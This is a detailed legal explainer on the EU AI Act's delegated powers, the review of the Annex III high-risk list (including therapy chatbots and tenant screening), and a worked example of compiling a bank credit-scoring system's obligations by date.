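| Annex I | Adding the law on low-voltage electrical goods |
| Annex II | Letting police use live facial recognition to find people suspected of fraud |
| Area headings of Annex III | Creating a ninth area, for instance for the media |
| Annex VIII | Adding a field to the form for registering a high-risk system |
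| Annex IX | Changing what a provider must register before a real-world test |
| Annex X | Adding an EU database on migration |

The same is true of the dates on which the rules start to apply and of the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, although the Commission can limit those requirements for some products.

The two annexes that determine whether a system is high-risk are therefore amended by different procedures. The Commission can update the uses in Annex III, but adding a product law to Annex I takes the same legislative procedure as adding a ban. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, nonetheless writes that both annexes, unlike the list of bans, "can be updated over time".

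The Commission reviews the area headings less often than the uses listed under them. Under Article 112(2), reproduced in springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, it must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to extend the headings or add new ones. If it finds that either change is needed, it can only propose a law to make it.

The importance of a change does not always determine which of the two tables it falls in. The legislators had to use the Omnibus to remove two items from the registration form for exempt systems in Annex VIII, because the Commission cannot amend that annex. Yet the Commission could by delegated act require outside assessment for every recruitment tool on the market. The drafters seem to have considered each article separately, without applying a general rule about who can change what.

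### How a delegated act becomes law

The Commission must first consult experts designated by each member state. These experts advise but do not vote, unlike the committee of member-state representatives that votes on many implementing acts. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

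Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it must notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously. They then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If either objects, the act does not enter into force. If both tell the Commission that they will not object, the act can enter into force before the period ends.

Suppose the Commission decides that AI for screening tenants belongs in Annex III. Respondents to its 2025 consultation pointed out that no entry clearly covers it. The timetable might look like this:

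| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | The Commission consults national experts and publishes a draft |
| 10 January 2028 | The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council |
| 10 April 2028 | The three months end, unless Parliament or the Council has extended them |
| 10 July 2028 | The extended period ends without an objection |
| 20 July 2028 | The Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal |
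| 9 August 2028 | The act enters into force, on the twentieth day after publication |

Without an extension, the act could enter into force in early May, but 10 January matters more to a company that sells tenant-screening software. Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject a delegated act as a whole, so the wording on 10 January will apply unless they reject it.

The tenant-screening act should also state when the new duties begin, because otherwise the software would become high-risk on the day the act enters into force. The AI Act's own grace period covers only systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for Annex III start to apply, so it would not help a company that first put its software on the market in early 2028.

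Article 97 has no emergency procedure like those in some EU laws, which let a delegated act take effect at once and let Parliament and the Council object afterwards. If a new use of AI turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would still need to consult experts, adopt an act and wait until the objection period ended or both institutions said they would not object.

### Blocking an act or taking back the power

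An objection needs a majority of all Parliament's members, which is 361 of 720, or a qualified majority in the Council. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect in Parliament as voting against the objection. In July 2022, for example, Parliament voted on an objection to a delegated act that classed some nuclear and gas projects as sustainable investments. The objection got 278 votes, with 328 against, but it needed 353 and would have failed even if nobody had voted against it.

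In 2019, however, the Council vetoed a delegated act on how connected cars exchange data, after a long dispute over whether it favoured Wi-Fi over mobile networks. The veto also has an influence that barely shows in the voting record, because a Commission that expects strong opposition is likely to change its draft before adopting it.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke a power at any time. The decision takes effect the day after its publication, or on a later date specified in it. Only the powers specified in the decision end, and acts already in force remain valid. If Parliament revoked the power to add uses to Annex III because it disliked the entry on tenant screening, that entry would stay. Removing it would take a new law or a delegated act under Article 7(3), which the Commission could adopt only if Parliament had not revoked that power too.

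The powers last five years at a time and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before a term ends. At least nine months before each term ends, the Commission must report on how it has used them. For the twelve original powers, the first term runs from 1 August 2024 to the summer of 2029, so the report is due by about the start of November 2028 and any opposition by about the start of May 2029. The terms for Articles 2(13) and 30(2) began on 27 July 2026.

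Article 112(1) requires the Commission to review Annex III and the bans in Article 5 every year "until the end of the period of the delegation of power". If the delegated powers lapsed, the duty to review the bans each year would end too, even though the Commission cannot change the bans by delegated act.

### The shorter period for machinery

The delegated acts on machinery follow the Machinery Regulation's own procedure, which sets an objection period of two months that can be extended by another two. If the Commission notified a machinery act on 10 January 2028, the period would end on 10 March, or on 10 May if extended.

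Parliament and the Council usually have two months to object to a delegated act, extendable by two more, which the EU institutions agreed in 2016 as the normal minimum. The AI Act deliberately allows three months, extendable by three. This gives Parliament's committees more time to study a technical text, but it also makes the AI Act slower to change than most laws with delegated powers.

The difference matters for the Commission's planning in 2027 and 2028. The acts on machinery and the acts that limit duties for Section A products deal with closely related questions, and a company that makes both factory robots and lifts will want to see both sets of acts. Even if the Commission adopts them together, the machinery rules could be final two months earlier.

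### Can the Commission use Article 7 before December 2027?

The tenant-screening example starts in January 2028 because it is unclear whether the Commission can add a use to Annex III any earlier. The power to do so comes from Article 7, which is in Section 1 of the high-risk chapter. Under Article 113, Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, the Commission cannot use the power until then.

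Three arguments support an earlier date. First, Article 97 confers the power for five years from 1 August 2024, a term that would make little sense if the Commission had to wait more than three years to use the power. Second, Article 113 sets its dates "as regards AI systems classified as high-risk", which suits the duties of companies better than a power of the Commission. Third, the Commission stated in its May 2026 review that monitoring and revision of the Act apply even before the high-risk rules do. However, it did not claim that it could adopt a delegated act that early, and it proposed no change to Annex III.

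The wording of Article 113 is stronger evidence for the opposite view, that the delay also covers the Commission's power under Article 7. It exempts only Article 6(5) in these sections, which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification. That exemption would have been unnecessary if the delay covered only companies' duties. The legislators could have exempted Article 7 in the same way but did not. They had done this before in the Digital Services Act, where several of the Commission's delegated powers applied more than a year before most of the law.

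The Commission should therefore prepare any change to Annex III during 2027 but adopt it on or after 2 December. If it acted earlier, a company could argue in a national court that the new entry was invalid, and the dispute might take years to settle. Waiting would do little harm at present, since the Commission has not yet found a use it wants to add.

The same doubt affects the powers in Articles 6(6), 6(7) and 11(3), which are also in the delayed sections. The Article 43 power to require outside assessments is unaffected because its section has applied since August 2026. The powers over general-purpose models have been available for longer.

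### Why delegated acts cannot touch essential elements

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets Parliament and the Council delegate only the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. They must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The Court of Justice decides on objective grounds whether an element is essential, so Parliament and the Council cannot settle the question by calling it non-essential.

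The leading judgment is C-355/10, a 2012 case on border surveillance at sea. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border checks, allowed further measures on surveillance without new legislation. The Council used this power to adopt a decision setting rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency. Under these rules, guards could stop and search ships, seize them, detain the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. Parliament asked the Court to annul the decision.

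The Court did so for two reasons. Giving border guards such powers required political choices between conflicting interests, which was a task for the legislature. The powers also interfered so seriously with the fundamental rights of the people on board that the legislature had to be involved. The Court left the rules in effect until new ones could replace them, and Parliament and the Council passed a regulation in 2014. The case concerned an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same test to delegated acts.

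In a second judgment, C-286/14 from 2016, the Court explained the difference between supplementing a law and amending it. An EU regulation on funding for transport, energy and telecoms networks allowed the Commission to set out funding priorities for transport in more detail. The Commission wrote them into an annex to the regulation. Parliament objected to the method, and the Court annulled the Commission's act.

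The Court held that amending a law and supplementing it are distinct powers. A power to amend lets the Commission change or repeal non-essential parts of the law. When the Commission supplements a law, it can only fill in detail that the legislators left open, and it must respect everything already in the text. It must also do this in a separate act, so that readers can see which rules come from the legislators and which from the Commission.

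### Testing the power to add a use to Annex III

An entry in Annex III can cost a company a great deal, so deciding whether to list landlords' software is partly a political choice that requires weighing tenants' interest in fair treatment against the freedom to conduct a business. A critic could also argue that Annex III determines who has to follow the Act's main rules, and that a law's reach is one of its essential elements.

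The power probably passes the test, because the legislators made most of these choices themselves. They fixed the eight areas, the duties that follow from a listing and the level of risk that a new use must reach. Comparing a new use with those already in the annex takes judgement, but it leaves the Commission much less freedom than the Council had in the border case. A high-risk listing also leaves the product on the market and is meant to protect the people affected.

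In September 2025 the General Court took a fairly generous view of such powers when it dismissed Austria's challenge to the delegated act on nuclear and gas investments, holding that the Commission had not exceeded its powers. The General Court's judgments can be appealed to the Court of Justice. Few entries in Annex III are likely to be as controversial as nuclear power.

A court could still annul an individual entry without questioning the Commission's power to amend the list. For example, if the Commission listed AI companions for lonely people under "essential services" because no better heading existed, it would in effect be creating a new area. Removing a use may also be harder to defend than adding one, since it takes away protection that the legislators had decided to give people's rights. The conditions in Article 7(3) seem intended to address this objection.

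### Testing the power to limit duties under Article 2(13)

Article 2(13) is more difficult. The duties it lets the Commission limit include risk management, data quality and human oversight, which are central to the AI Act. The article also states that the Commission's acts will "supplement" the AI Act. Under the 2016 judgment, a supplementing act must respect the existing text, but an act that frees device makers from part of Article 9 appears to change what that article requires.

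The best argument that a delegated act does not rewrite Article 9 is that the legislators created the exception themselves. The first sentence of Article 2(13) provides that certain duties "may be limited" where two conditions are met, and the Commission only identifies the cases that meet them.

The drafting history suggests that the legislators saw the problem. In the May compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026), recital 5 empowered the Commission to adopt delegated acts "to identify" such cases. In the final text, the recital says the Commission is to supplement the regulation by identifying them. But recital 45 of the same law introduces this power with the words "In order to amend certain non-essential elements". The binding article uses "supplement", so that word should prevail, but an opponent could cite the inconsistency.

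Because of this choice of word, the Commission cannot rewrite Articles 9 to 25 under this power, and each of its acts has to fit with the rest of the AI Act, including the aim of protecting fundamental rights. An act that set aside the data requirements in Article 10 for all medical devices would probably exceed these limits. Device law has no comparable rules on bias, so the Commission would be deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate in return for lower costs, a political choice of the kind the Court reserved for the legislature.

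The power itself is therefore likely to be valid, but the Commission has less room than device makers may hope.

### The argument over law that the Commission can amend

Delegated powers, which let officials adjust a law as they learn, are one way to soften a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, regulators can easily control it, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that controlling it is slow and expensive.

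The Commission can use its delegated powers to make smaller adjustments within the AI Act's existing structure, but not to add a new chapter. Smuha recounts that the Commission's 2021 draft had no rules on general-purpose models, and that legislators added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They could do so only because the bill was still under negotiation. If ChatGPT had appeared after the Act became law, the delegated powers would have been little help in adding those rules.

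The main consideration against amending the annexes is legal certainty. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules which change too often fail as law because people cannot plan around them. A start-up that builds tenant-screening software today has no high-risk duties, but if the Commission adds such software to the high-risk list, the start-up may have to show in 2028 that its training data were representative. If it did not record where the data came from, it may have to start again.

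This risk is real but easy to exaggerate, because companies can see from the eight areas where new duties could appear, the Commission publishes its yearly reviews, and the objection period gives several months' notice. A company whose product is close to a listed use can keep good records from the beginning. The uncertainty is greatest for products near the edge of an area, because it is hard to guess how far the Commission will go.

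The objection about democratic control is stronger. Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, and the majority rules favour the Commission. They also have little say over what the Commission leaves undone, because it decides when to use its powers where a law sets no deadline. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 in which the Commission prioritised a review of the computing threshold over the systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting. Parliament did not vote on these choices, which affect how strictly the Act treats the largest models.

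As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act under the AI Act. It has concentrated on implementing acts and other preparations. According to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, its priorities for 2026 were procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, responds to one of the resulting drafts.

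The first of the yearly reviews meant to keep Annex III up to date was also late. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission finished the review in May 2026 and found no reason to change the list.

The changes that unsettled companies came from the legislators. The Omnibus, which postponed most of the high-risk rules, was published in the Official Journal only nine days before many of them were due to apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Companies that had prepared for August 2026 because they expected the Act's timetable to hold had reason to feel misled, but letting the Commission amend less of the Act would not have helped them.

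This experience weakens the claim that leaving changes to legislators makes the law more stable. Still, delegated powers are easiest to justify for technical matters that go out of date, such as the computing threshold or the codes for notified bodies. Article 2(13) is much harder to justify on those grounds because its purpose is to reduce duplicate duties, which has little to do with keeping up with technology. It is also the only one of the fourteen powers with a fixed deadline.

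The legislators could answer some of the criticism with two small amendments. They could state the date from which the Commission may use each power, which would settle the doubt about Article 7. They could also guarantee a minimum transition period for any use the Commission adds to Annex III, so that a company with a product already on the market would know how long it had to comply.

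## How the list of high-risk uses is reviewed and changed

The Commission looks for uses to add to Annex III in the yearly reviews that Article 112 requires. Before it can add a use, such as tenant screening, it has to show that the use passes a test in Article 7.

### The test for adding or modifying a use

Article 7(1), reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, sets two conditions for adding or modifying a use. The systems must be for use in one of Annex III's eight areas. They must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the systems already listed. The European Commission concludes in its report on the first review that novelty or public concern alone does not meet the second condition.

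The systems already listed differ widely, and Article 7 doesn't specify which ones to use for the comparison. In the first review, the Commission compared cameras that detect traffic offences with the listed law enforcement uses. It found the cameras less risky, mainly because traffic offences are typically administrative and have milder consequences than crimes. Comparing similar uses is sensible, but it makes it harder to add new law enforcement uses, because those already listed are very intrusive. The wording would also allow a comparison with the annex as a whole.

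To assess the risk, the Commission must take eleven criteria into account, lettered (a) to (k) in Article 7(2). They fall into five groups:

- **Purpose and scale (a, b):** what the provider intends the system for, and how widely people use it or are likely to.
- **How the system works (c, d):** how much data it processes and how sensitive the data are, how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it.
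- **Harm (e, f, i):** whether the system has caused harm or serious concern, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. An outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse.
- **The people affected (g, h):** whether they depend on the outcome or can opt out, and whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the deployer.
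- **Benefits and existing law (j, k):** how much good the system is likely to do, and whether EU law already provides effective redress or substantially reduces the risk.

The Act sets no weights or minimum scores for these criteria, and the Commission considers that it has some discretion in the overall assessment. It can add a use to the list before anyone has been harmed, because criterion (e) also covers documented concerns about likely harm. Claims for damages don't count as redress under criterion (k), so a victim's right to sue for damages is not a reason to leave a use off the list.

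### Removing or narrowing a use

The Commission can remove a use under Article 7(3) only if the systems no longer pose any significant risk, judged by the same criteria, and the removal does not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. In its report, the Commission paraphrases the first condition as no longer posing a "high risk of harm", which would be easier to meet, but the Act's wording is binding.

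The words "no longer" suggest that the Commission can remove a use only if something has changed since the legislators listed it, such as the technology or the other laws that apply to it. The Commission probably cannot remove a use just because it thinks the legislators were too cautious.

It is less clear which conditions apply if the Commission narrows an entry, for example by limiting the one on exam scoring to university exams. Article 7(1) covers modifications, but its risk test is better suited to widening an entry than to narrowing it. The Commission writes in its draft classification guidelines that it may "amend or remove" uses where both conditions of Article 7(3) are met, which suggests that it would apply these stricter conditions to narrowing. That is the safer reading, because otherwise the Commission could avoid the conditions for removal by narrowing an entry bit by bit.

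### How often the Commission must review the list

The yearly review covers the uses in Annex III and the bans in Article 5, but not the product laws in Annex I. The Commission sends its findings to Parliament and the Council. It must review the area headings in Annex III by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

Under this schedule, a use that poses a new kind of risk can stay off the list for a long time. If a harmful use fits none of the eight areas, the Commission may at any time propose a law to add a heading, but it has no duty to consider doing so before 2028.

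The first review was late. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that it would finish the review in April 2026. The report, COM(2026) 234, is dated 20 May.

### The first review: consultations and incident records

Article 112(11) requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative" method for these reviews. For the first review, the European Commission consulted the member states, asked the public for views and studied records of incidents involving AI.

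The Commission put its questions to the member states in meetings of AI Board subgroups in May and June 2025. Many of the states present saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it was too early to amend a list whose rules did not yet apply. Two states did raise concerns about particular uses.

A public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations. Companies sent 150 and civil society groups 56. About a fifth of respondents wanted to add new uses or areas to the list or widen its existing entries. The Commission counted those who did not comment on the question as satisfied with the list, so the other four-fifths include an unknown number of respondents who had no opinion.

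For evidence of actual harm, the Commission used the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD). It contained 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted them as follows:

1. Almost half were outside the AI Act or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection.
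2. About 10% concerned AI in products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which Annex I is likely to cover.
3. Others came under the transparency rules or involved only hypothetical harm.
4. About 30% needed a closer look. Two-thirds of these related to the bans in Article 5, and one-third were likely to fall in an Annex III area.

That left roughly 380 incidents, a tenth of the total, to compare with the listed uses. Many, such as the use of algorithms to flag people on housing benefit for fraud, matched an existing entry. Others were less risky than the listed uses or lacked enough detail to classify. A "considerable number" fell in one of the areas but did not clearly match an entry. Political disinformation, mostly through deepfakes, was the main example.

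### How reliable the evidence is

The monitor collects its reports automatically, mostly from news coverage. The Commission accepts that the data are incomplete and partly unverified, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries are often too short for precise classification. It therefore mostly uses terms such as "substantial part" rather than exact proportions, so readers can't tell how many of the roughly 380 incidents fell outside the listed uses.

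News coverage also favours certain kinds of harm. A fake video of a politician is more likely to be reported than a rejected rental application, and the applicant may never learn that AI was involved. The method is therefore better at finding dramatic misuse than unfair decisions about individuals, although most of Annex III concerns such decisions. The consultations partly make up for this, since respondents could point to problems that the news had not covered.

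The evidence was also a year old when the report came out. AI companions and agents developed quickly during that year, so the incident figures probably understate their importance.

### The uses the Commission is monitoring

The Commission made no change to Annex III but flagged several uses for monitoring. The table shows the area closest to each.

| Use | Closest area | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
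| Therapy and companion chatbots | None clearly | Most match no listed use |
| Tenant screening, and checks on customers by telecoms and utility companies | 5. Essential services | The entry on credit scoring may cover only some of it |
| Pricing car, home or disability insurance | 5. Essential services | The entry covers only life and health insurance |
| Decisions on evacuations and lockdowns | 5. Essential services | The entry covers emergency calls, dispatch and patient triage |
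| Debt collection | 5 or 8. Justice and democratic processes | The Commission does not know how common it is or how much harm it does |
| Infrastructure systems that are not safety components | 2. Critical infrastructure | The entry covers only safety components |
| Political disinformation | 8. Justice and democratic processes | It may or may not count as influencing an election |
| Deciding on driving, firearms or explosives permits | None clearly | There is little evidence of harm |

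The Commission rejected other suggestions because it considered the risk too low. For example, one member state suggested personalised learning, but the Commission found no incidents involving AI that helps people study on their own, and little other evidence of high risk.

### Therapy and companion chatbots

A therapy chatbot offers emotional support or guidance on mental health, while a companion chatbot acts as a friend or partner. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots that are not medical devices should be high-risk, and many consultation respondents raised both kinds. Smith (2026) writes in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* that therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and still fall entirely outside the high-risk class.

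"Entirely" goes too far, because existing rules already catch some of these chatbots:

- **Medical device law.** A chatbot marketed for a specific condition, such as depression, is probably a medical device. If it needs a notified body, it is also high-risk under Article 6(1).
- **The Annex III entry on emotion recognition.** A chatbot is high-risk if its provider intends it to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a user's voice or face. The European Commission gives the similar example of a smartwatch that uses heart rate to monitor its owner's mood.
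- **The bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b).** These cover chatbots that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities.
- **Transparency rules.** Users must know that they are talking to a machine.

Suppose a provider sells a text-only chatbot as a "wellbeing coach" and makes no medical claims for it. The words a user types are not biometric data. Unless the chatbot is harmful enough to be banned, it has to meet the transparency rules but none of the high-risk requirements. The provider largely controls this outcome through its choice of features and advertising, even if lonely or depressed people use the chatbot just as they would use a medical one.

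The chatbot has a good chance of meeting the risk condition for the Commission to add it to Annex III. Users tell it about their health, no professional checks its replies, many users are vulnerable, and bad advice to a suicidal person can have irreversible results. On the other hand, users can in principle stop using it at any time, and it may help people who would otherwise get no support.

The condition on areas is the main obstacle to listing therapy chatbots. The closest area is access to and enjoyment of essential services, but its existing entries concern systems that affect who gets a service, on what terms or how quickly, whereas a therapy chatbot provides the service itself. A supporter of listing could argue that therapy belongs there because the Commission's draft guidelines suggest that health care may be an essential private service. But a chatbot that really provides health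 care is probably a medical device already, and one that does not is hard to describe as an essential service.

Companion chatbots fit even less well, so listing them would probably take a new law.

The European Commission plans to see how existing rules deal with the risks of therapy chatbots before it considers amending Annex III. It noted that most of these chatbots match no listed use but did not say whether they fall in one of the eight areas. It could answer that now, because the question is legal and does not depend on evidence of harm. If they fall outside all eight areas, further monitoring cannot lead to a delegated act, and the Commission would do better to start preparing legislation.

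The European Commission has already proposed a separate law for children. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots would no longer be able to play the role of human friends to minors.

Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the proposal of 17 September 2026 covers AI companions that minors can access, and also general chatbots. Their providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This rule would address the main worry about companions more directly than the AI Act's requirements on data or documentation would, but it would do little for a lonely adult who uses a service closed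 to minors.

Roeingh also asks how a provider can test for harm that may only emerge over time. Listing companions in Annex III would not solve this problem, because Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance, and there is no agreed measure of emotional dependency.

### Tenant screening

The condition on areas is much easier for tenant screening to meet. Recital 58 of the AI Act names housing as an example of an essential service, and the European Commission repeats this in its draft guidelines. A landlord's decision on whether someone gets a home is also similar to the decisions on loans and benefits that the area already covers.

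The argument that the existing heading already covers tenant screening is strong, since the legislators described housing as an essential service in the recital, though an opponent could reply that the recital mentions housing only to explain why credit scores matter, and that letting a flat is not a service in the ordinary sense. The Commission has not settled the point. Its review left open whether new evidence would justify adding an entry under point 5 or changing the area's heading, and the Commission has no power to change the heading.

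Some screening software may not need a new entry. The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service or repay credit. It treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to produce credit scores that decide access to housing. The existing entry on credit scoring therefore probably covers software that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent on time. The entry on public benefits covers public authorities' systems for allocating social housing.

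That leaves software that assesses applicants on other grounds, such as whether they are likely to damage the flat or annoy the neighbours. The table compares this software with the text-only therapy chatbot.

| Article 7 question | Therapy chatbot | Tenant screening on grounds other than payment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in one of the eight areas? | Doubtful | Probably, as access to an essential service |
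| Does it process sensitive data? | Usually, on mental health | Sometimes, depending on the sources it uses |
| Can a person override it? | Rarely during a conversation | Yes, if the landlord looks beyond the score |
| Can people opt out? | Yes, although dependent users may struggle to | Hardly, if most landlords use it |
| Is there an imbalance of power? | Yes, with vulnerable users | Yes, especially where housing is scarce |
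| Does existing law reduce the risk? | Partly, through the bans and transparency rules | Partly, through data protection and equality law |

Tenant screening seems close to credit scoring in risk, because a wrong score from either can shut someone out of a basic need. If the Commission can show that landlords in the EU widely use screening software, it should have a fairly strong case for adding it to the high-risk list.

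The Commission can also address some uses without amending Annex III. In this example, it referred many suggestions from the consultation to its guidelines, where it can explain that an existing entry already covers a use. Guidelines don't have to pass the Article 7 test, and Parliament and the Council don't have the right to object that they have with a delegated act. This is quicker than amending the annex, but a court could find that the Commission had interpreted an entry too broadly.

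### Does waiting for evidence delay protection?

The European Commission argues that gaps will be easier to identify once it has published its guidelines and authorities have experience with the high-risk rules. It also expects regulatory sandboxes to provide evidence. Critics can object that people remain unprotected while the Commission waits for experience with rules that do not yet apply.

The Commission's argument is convincing for uses close to an existing entry. Until it is clear how far the entry on credit scoring extends, nobody can say exactly which part of tenant screening the list leaves out. Adding an overlapping entry too early could also confuse companies about which entry applies.

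The argument is weaker for uses far from any entry. The high-risk rules will require registration, logs and incident reports for listed systems, but the provider of an unlisted therapy chatbot has none of these duties. The Commission has asked national authorities to pay particular attention to unlisted uses in the eight areas once enforcement begins. The authorities will have to rely largely on complaints, news reports and their own investigations for information about these uses.

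The wait will also be longer than the Commission expected. When the Commission wrote the report, the Annex III rules could still have started on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, so there will be hardly any experience with them before 2028. A decision based on a full year of enforcement would come in 2029 at the earliest, and the procedure for a delegated act would add several months.

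So far, though, the delay has made little difference to people's protection. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, even to systems already in Annex III, so adding a use in 2026 would mainly have given its providers more time to prepare. The delay will begin to reduce protection if the Commission still lacks the evidence to act when that date arrives.

The Commission can gather that evidence without enforcement experience. Article 7 allows it to rely on reports and documented concerns, and it used incident reports to find that Article 5's bans left a gap on intimate deepfakes before anyone had enforced that article. Without waiting for 2028, it could ask landlords' associations how many members use screening software, or commission research on people who use therapy chatbots.

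### The second review

The Commission wrote in May that its next assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings when the assessment was finished. It planned to collect data with national authorities beforehand, especially on the uses it had flagged. It does not appear to have published a second report by early December. If the yearly deadline is 1 August, the anniversary of the Act's entry into force, the report is already late.

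AI companions appear to remain on the agenda. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum, in which companies and civil society groups advise the Commission, discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its work. At the same meeting, the AI Office gave an overview of recent technological developments, including incidents.

For the second review, the Commission can use its own draft guidelines, which it did not have when it assessed the uses raised in the first. It should therefore be able to say which flagged uses an existing entry already covers and which would need a delegated act or a new law.

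## Compiling one system's obligations for a given date: a worked example

Parliament and the Council, the Commission, national legislators and the courts can all change a system's obligations, so any list of those obligations is correct only for a particular date. A company can keep the list as a register with one row per obligation and check it whenever the law or the system changes.

### The procedure

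1. Write down the system's intended purpose, the company's role (provider, deployer or both) and the date for which the register should be correct. Note also when the system first went on the market or into use.
2. Download the consolidated AI Act from EUR-Lex. Then check the Official Journal for later amendments, and for delegated acts that supplement the Act without changing its text.
3. Test the system against each ban in Article 5.
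4. Classify the system under Annex I and the product law concerned, then under Annex III and the exemption in Article 6(3).
5. List the AI Act's duties for each role, with the date each one starts.
6. Add duties from sectoral law, data protection law and national law.
7. Add the standards and guidelines that help to meet each duty, and mark them as non-binding.
8. Record the version of every source and the day someone last checked it.

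A consolidated text merges a law with its amendments, but the Official Journal prevails if the two differ. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists its consolidated version as 02024R1689-20260727. The last eight digits are the version's date, 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force. If EUR-Lex shows a later date than the register does, someone needs to check what has changed.

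### When each part of the Act applies

The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models and governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two newest bans |
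| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |

The last two dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of the high-risk chapter. The articles on registration, incident reports and the right to an explanation are elsewhere in the Act, so they have formally applied since August 2026. They have no practical effect yet because they concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is delayed. The Commission's timeline fits this reading, since for August 2026 it lists enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, bans, transparency and literacy, but not of any high-risk duty.

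### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules started to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. The article gives that date as "the date of application of Chapter III", but different parts of the chapter have different dates. The sensible reading is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products, since recital 39 of the European Union's Omnibus refers to the date on which the relevant provisions apply.

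For products made in series, the relevant date is when the first unit is sold. If a manufacturer sells its first lift with AI-controlled doors in June 2028, it can go on selling the same type and model for years without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The Act does not define "significant change". According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose.

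This definition suits older systems badly because they never had a conformity assessment in which their provider could have planned a change. The provider can still record the system's design before the deadline, along with the routine updates it expects, such as quarterly retraining. An authority would not have to accept this record, but without one the provider would struggle to show what had stayed the same.

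For a system that scores loan applicants, the test might work out like this:

| Change after the deadline | Is it significant? |
|---|---|
| A new screen layout for loan officers | Almost certainly not |
| Retraining the same model on more recent loans | Only if it affects compliance, for example by making errors more common in one group of applicants |
| Adding account transactions as a source of data | Probably |
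| Using the score to choose tenants | Yes under the recital, because the purpose changes; Article 111(2) itself mentions only design |

The exemption has no end date for private companies, so they benefit from launching systems shortly before the deadline. It matters less for credit scoring than for lifts, because credit models lose accuracy as the economy changes, and banks can rarely go long without changing them.

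**Public authorities.** Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged, and sooner if they change significantly. A council that has used software to assess benefit claims since 2025 therefore has until August 2030, but if the supplier redesigns the software in 2028, the new version must comply immediately.

Components of the large EU databases in Annex X have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027. The Omnibus did not change that cut-off when it moved the others. A component that enters service in October 2027 therefore seems to fall under the rule for public authorities, and would have to comply five months earlier than an older one.

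### The bank's system

A bank has developed a machine-learning system that estimates how likely applicants for unsecured consumer loans are to repay. The bank first used it to score a live application in March 2026. Loan officers see the score and make the final decision, but they nearly always follow the score. The bank plans to switch on 2 December 2027 to a redesigned version that also analyses applicants' account transactions.

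The bank is both provider and deployer. In Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 3, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The date of the first live score matters because a trial on old applications would probably not count as use for the intended purpose.

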